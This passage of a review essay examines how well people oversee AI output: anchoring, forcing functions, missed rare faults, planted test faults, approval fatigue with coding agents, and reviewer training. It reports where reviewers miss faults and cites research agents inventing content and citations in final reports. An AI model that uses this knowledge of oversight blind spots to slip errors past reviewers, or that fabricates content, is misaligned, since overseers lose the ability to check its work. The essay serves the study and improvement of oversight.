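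Of the 33 problems that the assisted group reported, 19 matched no inserted error. Some of these may have been real faults in the original paper, and others false alarms. In one session, the audit agent claimed to have found a numerical error but withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

A separate test in *DiscoveryAgent* suggests that the organisation of a record matters too. AI auditors tried to identify which of 50 claims the researchers had altered, and did better with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those of two other research agents. In one case, a report gave a coverage figure of 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The dataset summary didn't contain the true figure, only a pointer to another file. In another case, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning about reused data, because the evidence was scattered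 across several experiments. A person with an hour to review them would probably struggle with the same records.

### Speed, satisfaction and long reports

Other tests of agent displays measured easier tasks than error detection. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people looked up facts in agents' records, such as how an agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. With the new interface, they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the older one. Without one person's score of 50%, accuracy with the older interface would have been about 84%. Faster look-up is useful to a reviewer who already knows what to look for, but participants didn't have to decide whether the agent had done its task properly.

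In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten developers tried a new review tool on their own projects for three days. They reported that they could see what an agent had changed more clearly and more quickly. These impressions don't establish that oversight improved, since participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin's team also felt more confident but did not find more errors.

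The same gap exists for long research reports, which may draw on dozens of web pages. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) had people compare 20 pairs of reports, one illustrated and one text-only in each pair, on readability, usability, how efficiently they could take in information, and overall preference. These criteria don't test accuracy, so a report with a false statistic in an attractive chart could win on all four.

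Errors in these reports often arise when the system combines its findings. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through research systems in which several agents search, summarise and write. Agents that summarised a single document made few mistakes, but almost all the others made many. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the rest. About 31% of those were invented content, and the rest were faulty or missing citations. Hirsch and colleagues found the errors by comparing each agent's output with the material it had received. A review screen could offer the same comparison by showing a paragraph of the report next to the notes the orchestrator wrote it from, but Hirsch and colleagues didn't test whether this would help human reviewers catch more errors.

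## Order, time pressure and the mix of cases

Reviewers who see the same output, evidence and AI verdict can still reach different decisions, depending on when the verdict appears, how much time they have and what the previous cases were like. An organisation can adjust all three without changing the content of the display.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A reviewer who sees an AI's estimate early may start from it and adjust too little. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

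$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the person's final estimate. If a pathologist thinks 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually reduces error, so a weight of 0.5 can be reasonable. It becomes a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

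In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's help. The AI's figure influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own earlier figures did. Performance improved overall, but wrong advice overturned a previously correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure, applied to half of the images, didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the influence of the AI's figure. More experienced participants depended on the AI less.

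One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested the effect of this order with mock criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three defendants and received an assessment from a fictitious AI, which was wrong about the third. Across two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before giving their own judgment.

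*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) also found that professionals who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's predictions immediately, and others only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who judged first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed. They took no longer than the others, but they found the AI less useful. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, seeing its predictions from the start marginally improved performance. The improvement would have been larger if the radiologists hadn't also followed the AI's mistakes.

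Reviewers who judge first may therefore anchor on their own first answer instead of the AI's. The radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The software already has both answers, so it could automatically send disagreements to a second reviewer.

This remedy also requires a reviewer who can form a useful judgment alone. A reviewer can assess a short factual claim before seeing an automated fact-check, but it isn't practical to write a whole program before reviewing the AI's version. A first guess also offers limited protection when the reviewer knows little about the subject. Recchia and colleagues found that confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers still rose in that case.

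### Forcing people to engage

Recording a judgment first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes people think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 online participants. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

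In one forcing design, people answered first and could then revise. In a second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure.

| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
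|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied by the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it in 64% of cases with an immediate suggestion and 48% with a forcing design. Forcing cut over-reliance, measured against people without the AI, from 41 points to 22, but participants still did much worse on these questions than that group. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, they followed wrong advice in 26% of cases with forcing and 30% with an immediate suggestion, which wasn't a significant difference.

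Average accuracy hardly changed because it rose 19 points when the AI was wrong but fell about 5 points when the AI was right. On these rough figures, forcing would lower average accuracy if the AI were right more than 79% (19/24) of the time, though an organisation worried about missed faults might still want to use forcing.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity, but the direct comparison only partly supports it. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but not as more difficult. They trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though neither difference was significant. The clearer pattern was that people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

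Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on the full task rose from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy mental effort and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient alone (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%). The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a simple delay.

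A newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), tested forcing questions on longer AI output. The 214 participants worked on five writing tasks with plans and drafts from GPT-4o, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error. After a first look, one group only clicked "Proceed". Another had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a third had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a fourth did both.

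People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered a failed step accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that clicked "Proceed". The team concluded that looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but this conclusion depends on a comparison with another exercise that may itself have increased over-reliance.

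In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with clicking "Proceed" (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). This analysis ranked the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw averages and also reversed which tasks people did better on. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had counted errors as successes, in which case looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of an error. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is poor evidence that looking for assumptions either helps or hurts accuracy.

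Thinking harder also doesn't help much if reviewers lack the knowledge to judge the case. They would do better to say they don't know, but AI advice seems to discourage this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in experiments that people were less willing to withhold judgment when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than without advice. A review screen could offer "I can't tell" as prominently as "accept" and "reject", though these experiments didn't test that.

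### When nearly every case is sound

In most of these experiments, the AI is wrong far more often than a deployed system would be. It was wrong on a quarter of Buçinca's questions and a third of Agudo's cases, and three of Ghosh's five plans contained an error. Someone who approves an agent's actions might see one serious fault in a thousand cases. AISI lists the effect of this imbalance on human auditors as an open research problem. The best evidence on this effect comes from visual search, where people look for a target in a picture.

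In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a simplified version of luggage screening.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When targets were rare, people became quicker to decide that nothing was there, although the targets were no harder to see. Experts do this too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test cases to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when half of the cases they read were cancers.

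Signal detection theory distinguishes two possible reasons for this. One is lower sensitivity, meaning people have become worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones. The other is a shift in the decision criterion, the amount of suspicion they need before they reject a case.

Suppose each output gives a reviewer some level of suspicion. For sound outputs, it follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty outputs, the curve has the same shape but an average of 2. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, here 2. The reviewer rejects anything above the criterion. If faults are rare and the criterion rises from 1 to 2, the results for 1,000 outputs with 10 faults are:

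| | Criterion at 1 | Criterion at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs missed, of 10 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Sound outputs rejected, of 990 | 157 | 23 |
| Average accuracy | 84% | 97% |

The reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones as well as before and makes fewer mistakes in total, but misses three times as many faults. The higher criterion avoids about 135 false alarms and causes 3.4 extra misses, a ratio of roughly 40 to 1. The change is sensible if a missed fault does less damage than 40 false alarms, which is not the case when the fault is an agent deleting a customer's records.

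Later experiments support this explanation. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that rarity shifted people's criterion for reporting a target but did not change their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell whether a target was present. When Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) put targets in 98% of pictures, false alarms rose instead. They concluded that rarity affects how suspicious people must be before they report a target and how soon they stop looking.

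Some misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people had often noticed the rare target but had already pressed the wrong key, and that they caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. An undo button is therefore an easy addition to a review screen, but it only solves part of the problem. In later experiments with simulated luggage, people missed many targets even when they could correct themselves.

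All of this research concerns pictures, which people judge in seconds. Reading a long answer or a record of an agent's actions takes many more decisions, so the miss rates may be quite different. Still, experiments in which a quarter or more of the AI's outputs are wrong probably overstate how many faults reviewers would catch in ordinary use.

### Planting known faults

To make rare threats appear more common, airports use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The software then shows screeners whether they caught or missed the added weapon. Review software could similarly mix outputs with known faults into the queue.

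Wolfe's 2007 experiments suggest why this might work. Several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback succeeded. People then kept the better criterion through periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Planted cases spread thinly through a queue are a weaker version of this practice and may have less effect.

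Suppose a queue has 1,000 outputs, 10 of them faulty. Raising the share of faults from 1% to 10% would mean planting 100 more, which adds a tenth to the workload. If that moved the criterion in the example from 2 back to 1, reviewers would catch 8.4 of the 10 real faults instead of 5, but they would also reject 157 sound outputs instead of 23, and someone would have to handle the extra false alarms. Planting faults makes reviewers more suspicious, but it doesn't help them catch a fault that looks exactly like sound work.

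Planting faulty cases lets the organisation directly measure *W*, reviewers' accuracy on faulty outputs, which ordinary review does not. The organisation knows which planted cases are faulty, so it can count how many of them reviewers catch. If they catch 50 of 100, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 40% and 60%.

Planted faults may not resemble real ones. In airports, a projected image of a weapon can look slightly pasted on, and screeners may learn to look for that. Reviewers may also learn the habits of a person who inserts errors into AI-written code by hand. The choice of faults also largely determines reviewers' scores. Participants in Dissanayake's coding experiment fixed some defects far more often than others, so an organisation could get a reassuring or an alarming result from the same reviewers.

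Using real faults that earlier reviewers missed would make the planted cases more realistic, though it can't cover kinds of fault that nobody has discovered. Reviewers may also come to assume that every suspicious case is a drill. If this makes them react less urgently, the feedback has to make clear immediately which alarms are real. A planted agent action needs a safe test environment, because a reviewer who misses the fault will approve the action.

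An automated filter, such as the checker described earlier, can also make faults more common in the review queue without planting any, because the outputs it flags are more likely to be faulty. But reviewers who saw only those outputs would never see the faults it missed.

### Approval prompts

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users read the first few prompts carefully, but after a hundred harmless ones, they click "approve" out of habit. This is habituation, a weakening response to something that recurs without consequence. It also fits the cost-benefit account of checking, since each harmless prompt lowers the expected benefit of reading the next.

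Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and gave approval fatigue as a reason to automate some of these decisions. In an earlier post, the company reported that sandboxing, which confines an agent to certain files and network connections, had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Fewer prompts should slow habituation, provided the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

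A 93% approval rate sounds like carelessness, but it can't show how many harmful requests users let through. With the earlier symbols, where *a* is now the share of requests that are sound, *R* is accuracy on sound requests and *W* is accuracy on harmful ones,

$$\text{approval rate} = a \times R + (1-a) \times (1-W)$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user rejects all 50, along with 20 sound ones they didn't like. A careless user rejects 70 at random, of which 3 or 4 are harmful on average. Both users approve 93% of requests, but *W* is 100% for the careful user and 7% for the careless one.

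Agreement with advice has the same weakness. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the usual measures don't separate people who rely on an AI from people who would have reached the same answer themselves. Agudo and colleagues give the example of RisCanvi, a system that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia are likely to reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures suggest rubber-stamping, but they don't show how many wrong assessments officials accepted, because the 18% covers only the high-risk group and the 3.2% covers all assessments.

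Approval can rise while supervision becomes more active. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. These figures don't show whether they caught more problems, which would require planted faults or an expert check of what they let through.

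In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that someone who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. They also consider dull, apparently pointless work a cause of poor oversight, and have studied whether an interface can improve the work.

### Changing the work of oversight

In an earlier study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's, then realised they couldn't finish. They described the work as frustrating and inefficient.

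The participants then designed their own screens on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or group answers, for example so that reviewers could concentrate on borderline grades. Two groups removed the choice to accept or reject each answer, because they thought it drew people back into grading everything. Unlike an approval prompt for every action, this saves effort but leaves most of the AI's decisions unreviewed, so the choice of cases matters a great deal. Some participants had chosen the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which are unlikely to be the ones where the AI fails.

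For the 2026 study, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on the assistant's behaviour. After about two months, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What tutors reported |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | More control and more interesting cases |
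| Sharing cases with other tutors | A sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Saving a case for later | Little used as intended, but helpful for raising cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | A more direct way to intervene, but little sense of connection |
| One update to the AI based on tutors' feedback | A clearer purpose, but they wanted continuous updates |

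Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, and the eighth reported no change. But the work remained repetitive, and tutors still doubted that their comments made any difference. All but one rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so, even though they praised the sharing feature. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, at the end of term, when their other work was increasing.

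Neither study measured accuracy. The workshops recorded how people approached the task and what they wanted from a screen, and the three-month study recorded how participants experienced the work. A tutor who is less bored may well catch more mistakes, but might also use the filter to avoid dull conversations that contain mistakes.

Measuring the tutors' accuracy would first have required agreement on what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed that they had seen one thing as a problem in one chat and "the opposite" as a problem in another, and several asked for common guidance. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and show tutors where they disagree, but that the teaching team or the AI's provider has to set the standard.

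## Training reviewers, and how it compares with changing the interface

Several of the tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations wanted common guidance on what counts as a mistake. Such guidance is a modest form of training, and an organisation can go much further by having reviewers practise on cases and giving them feedback. Fischhoff's 1982 review found that only intensive, personal feedback achieved much, and that even then the improvement was moderate. Later researchers built their training around that kind of feedback.

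### An hour of practice

*Debiasing Decisions* reports two experiments, funded by a research agency of the US intelligence services, on a single training session. In the first, 243 people in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video and the game both covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people) and the fundamental attribution error (attributing someone's behaviour to their character when the situation caused it). The second experiment, with 238 people, covered anchoring and two other biases.

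In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased their own decisions were and practises on new problems with immediate feedback. In one type of problem, a cake has turned out well although the baker used margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. To test whether the honey made the difference, players learn to keep the margarine and brown flour but replace the honey with sugar, because that could prove the theory wrong.

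Reviewers need the same habit. The advice Recchia's participants received included checking a Lojban phrase that appeared in both translations. Looking up *krixa*, the word GPT-4 had rejected, could have shown that GPT-4 was wrong.

Everyone took a test of the biases before the training, straight after it, and 8 weeks later (12 weeks in the second experiment). They also took a test of how well they could recognise the biases and tell them apart.

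| Training | Fall in bias at once | Fall in bias at follow-up | Knowledge of the biases, before and after (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% | 36 → 59 |
| First video | 19% | 20% | 35 → 69 |
| Second game | 32% | 24% | 36 → 63 |
| Second video | 26% | 19% | 39 → 74 |

About three quarters of the games' effect remained after two or three months, at least among the four fifths of participants who took the last test.

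The right-hand column helps explain why practice differs from a warning. People who watched a video became better at recognising biases than people who played a game, but the players became less biased. So knowing about a bias and avoiding it are partly separate skills, and a warning teaches only the first. Players who have just made an error and seen it scored also have less reason to think that only other people make it.

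Feedback may not fully explain the games' advantage over the videos. The games took twice as long and taught some logic and statistics that the videos left out. For anchoring, the bias that makes it risky to show an AI verdict early, the game and the video worked equally well.

A bigger weakness is that neither experiment had an untrained group. The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video, so that comparison is fair, but the percentages in the table compare people's results before and after training. Some of the improvement could come from taking a similar test for the second or third time. Some of the researchers had also helped make the games, although an independent party checked the analysis.

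The first experiment tested whether the training carried over to unfamiliar problems. Its confirmation bias test used six kinds of problem, and the game taught only three. Two months later, players were still less biased than before on both the taught kinds (by 0.24 standard deviations) and the untaught kinds (by 0.65). The difference wasn't significant once the researchers allowed for starting scores. This is encouraging because reviewers will meet errors that their trainers didn't anticipate, but it only shows that the training carried over from some written problems to others.

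### From a test to a decision

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried the first game on business students in Paris, who didn't know anyone would measure its effect. The students played it in sessions spread over about three weeks. In an ordinary class, they also solved a case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Only some of them had played the game by then.

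In the case, the student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The payoffs favour racing if the engine is likely to hold. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and looks inconclusive. A second graph shows the races without a failure, and only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail. Someone who wants to race can stop after the first graph, much as a reviewer can stop after reading a record that looks sensible.

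Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The difference of 13.4 points is significant (p = .022), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 24 points. Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, but their percentages give a relative reduction of about 19%.

The students' timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who had trained before the case, and keener students may have signed up for earlier sessions. To check for this, the researchers compared only students who played within a day before or after the case. Among those 50 students, 85.7% of the untrained and 50.0% of the trained chose to race. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, though the sample is small. The study was not preregistered.

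In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but they didn't give significantly more arguments against it (1.23, compared with 1.08) or mention the temperature more often. The training seems to have made them less ready to build a case for what they already favoured, without making them much better at finding evidence against it. A reviewer who has to spot a hidden fault also needs to be good at finding that evidence.

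Withdrawing was the right answer for every student, so training that simply made people more cautious would have looked like a success. This problem runs through all research on caution. Trained students were less confident in their choice, whichever one they made. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for confidence and still found an effect, but confidence isn't the same as willingness to take risks. A second case in which racing was correct would have settled whether the training improved judgment or only increased caution. In the terms used for reviewers, the study measured something like *W*, accuracy on faulty outputs, but did not measure *R*, accuracy on sound ones.

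### Training for the job itself

The best recent evidence that training can change real decisions has nothing to do with AI. Mohan, Chang and Fischhoff (2026), in *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines*, report with their colleagues on a trial of 800 emergency physicians. The game taught them to recognise older patients whose injuries were severe enough to need a trauma centre. The comparison group had the usual education. (Fischhoff wrote the sceptical 1982 review.)

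According to HealthDay's *Video Game Training May Improve Guideline-Concordant Trauma Triage* (2026), the physicians began with a two-hour session on a tablet and had 20-minute training afterwards. The researchers then followed the 41,073 injured patients the physicians treated. According to the news report *Video game could improve emergency doctors’ trauma decisions*, physicians who had played the game undertriaged 49% of the severely injured over the next year, compared with 57% in the other group. Undertriage means failing to send a severely injured patient to a hospital that can treat them properly, which is similar to a reviewer missing a serious fault.

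Physicians could avoid undertriage by sending every patient to a trauma center, so overtriage matters too. ReachMD's *Serious Game Training Lowered Undertriage In Trauma Triage Trial* (2026) reports no significant difference in overtriage, which makes general caution a less likely explanation for the improvement than in the racing case. Deaths and readmissions within 30 days also did not differ significantly, so the trial has so far shown better adherence to a guideline but not better health.

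Both results are differences between percentages. To compare them with the laboratory tests, one can turn each into an odds ratio (OR) and then, roughly, into standard deviations:

$$d \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \times |\ln(\text{OR})|$$

For undertriage, the odds ratio is (49/51)/(57/43), or 0.72, which gives *d* ≈ 0.18.

| What the researchers measured | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
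| Confirmation bias test, straight after the first game | 1.09 |
| The same test, two months later | 0.58 |
| The racing decision | 0.33 |
| Undertriage of real patients | 0.18 |

The table is a rough guide at most, because its rows cover different games and different people, and the first two compare the same people before and after training. Still, the effect gets smaller as the measure moves from a test that resembles the lesson to decisions at work. An organisation that trains reviewers should probably expect an effect nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

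Mohan complains in the same news report that people who find a problem with doctors' decisions too often look for ways around the doctor, such as AI-based tools and nudges. The trial partly supports her, because a few hours of practice changed what physicians did over a year of ordinary shifts. But the game's designers had a written triage guideline and knew the right answer to every practice case, while trainers of AI reviewers often have neither a guideline nor known answers.

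### AI-literacy training and wrong advice

General instruction about AI is easier to organise than practice on the job, and it is what many employers mean by training. A trial from the Lahore University of Management Sciences shows that people with such training can still make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

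In the summer of 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
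|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, where it would be about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

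Everyone in the trial had taken the course. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that without an untrained group the trial can't estimate the effect of training. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points, or 30. The trial does show that an employer can't treat a certificate in AI literacy as protection against wrong advice.

The 14 points also aren't a clean measure of over-reliance, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. Suppose a physician would score 75% alone and 85% with correct advice. If they ignored all the wrong advice, they would score 75%, ten points below the comparison group, without having relied on the AI. How much of the gap came from over-reliance therefore depends on how much the correct advice helped. It may not have helped much. In an earlier trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez describes,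 those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, those physicians had to write their own questions for the model, which is harder than reading a ready-made recommendation.

Courses about AI may also focus on the wrong problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If the problem is how people take advice of any kind, lessons on how language models work will address only part of it.

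### What experience protects against

Professional experience is a much longer training than any course. Dratsch and colleagues tested how far it protects people from wrong AI suggestions in a study of 27 radiologists, which Sánchez summarises. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The suggestion was always right for the first 10 mammograms, to make the system seem reliable, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

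| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a difference of less than 3 points when the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but was still wrong more often than right.

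Average accuracy can therefore make skilled reviewers seem hardly worth their cost when the AI is rarely wrong. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would be 9.5 percentage points more accurate on average than inexperienced ones if the AI were wrong 30% of the time, but only 2.8 points more accurate if it were wrong 1% of the time. A manager who saw only the smaller gap might conclude that the inexperienced group was nearly as good, although the very experienced group would still catch more than twice as many of the AI's errors.

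The study can't show that more training would give beginners the same protection, because years of practice can't be randomly assigned. The wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be in a clinic, and no patient depended on the answer. The ten correct suggestions at the start in effect taught participants to trust the system. Training for reviewers often starts the same way, with a demonstration in which everything works. A trainer could include some failures among the first cases, although this study doesn't test whether that would help.

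Experience may protect reviewers by giving them knowledge rather than by making them less biased. Sánchez cites research in which knowledge gaps contributed to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases did, and training aimed only at biases had inconsistent results. A reviewer who knows that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy can see that a recommendation to prescribe it to a pregnant patient is wrong, however fluent the recommendation is. For specialised outputs, teaching reviewers the subject may therefore help more than teaching them about confirmation bias. DeepMind's raters improved as they did more fact-checking, which fits this explanation, but the comparison was not randomised.

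### A display for physicians who already had training

After their first trial, the Lahore researchers tested an interface change. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 physicians, who again had training in AI, to one of two displays. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

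One group saw the recommendations as plain text. The other group also saw two accuracy measures when they opened the recommendation panel. ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests appeared at the top, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. An accuracy rating for that particular recommendation appeared below, as a number and a traffic light.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registration, explains where the colours came from. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software took the average:

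- Red: the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange: the average is at least as high as that, but below 100%.
- Green: all three models are 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. If the three models give 95%, 60% and 40%, the average is 65% and the light is red. If they give 95%, 95% and 50%, the average is exactly 80% and the light is orange, although one model's figure is well below that. Green requires complete agreement, so it should be rare. This is a sensible precaution because a green label may discourage checking.

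Physicians with the new display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = .016). Blinded reviewers marked the answers, so they couldn't favour one group.

This is a promising result for an uncertainty display, and better than most of the results in the earlier experiments. But everyone in the experiment already had training, so it didn't test what the training achieved or whether the display would help people without it. Untrained physicians might gain more, because they have more mistakes to avoid, or less, because they wouldn't know what to do about a red light.

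### What the 7.6 points could mean

The registered main aim was to improve scores on cases with flawed advice. But the headline result appears to average all six cases, and the same average could come from very different changes in *R*, the score on cases with sound advice, and *W*, the score on cases with flawed advice.

| Change with flawed advice | Change with sound advice | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice were flawed |
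|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 points | +0.8 points |
| +20 points | −4.8 points | +7.6 points | −3.6 points |

In the first row, the display helps physicians resist errors without making them doubt sound advice. In the second, it also makes them doubt sound advice, so their average would fall if the AI were more accurate. A hospital might accept the second result if wrong diagnoses were harmful enough, but it would need to know which row applied to its physicians.

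The traffic light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, and a deliberate error in an otherwise good recommendation could be fairly easy for other models to spot. A model's own mistakes may be harder to catch. A case that misleads ChatGPT may also mislead other models trained on similar text, and one of the three raters was the same model that gave the advice, so all three could be confidently wrong about the same case.

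It is also unclear which part of the display helped, because every physician in the new group saw both the general accuracy figure and the traffic light. The accuracy figure is a kind of warning. The traffic light shows the output of two further AI models, which is new information rather than debiasing under Soll and colleagues' definition. Much of the effect of the "nudge" in the title may therefore come from this added information.

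The trial also departed from its registration in a few ways. The researchers planned for 50 participants and had 72. A larger sample usually makes a result more reliable, but if researchers test their data at 50, find no significant effect and carry on to 72, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to 7 or 8%. There is no sign that this happened here. The study also finished early. Another copy of the registration (Syfrah, 2026) gives July 2026 as the expected date for the last participant, and the preprint appeared on 2 June. The researchers said in the registration that they would not share individual data, but in the preprint they promise to release it once a journal publishes the article. Other researchers could then calculate *R* and *W* separately.

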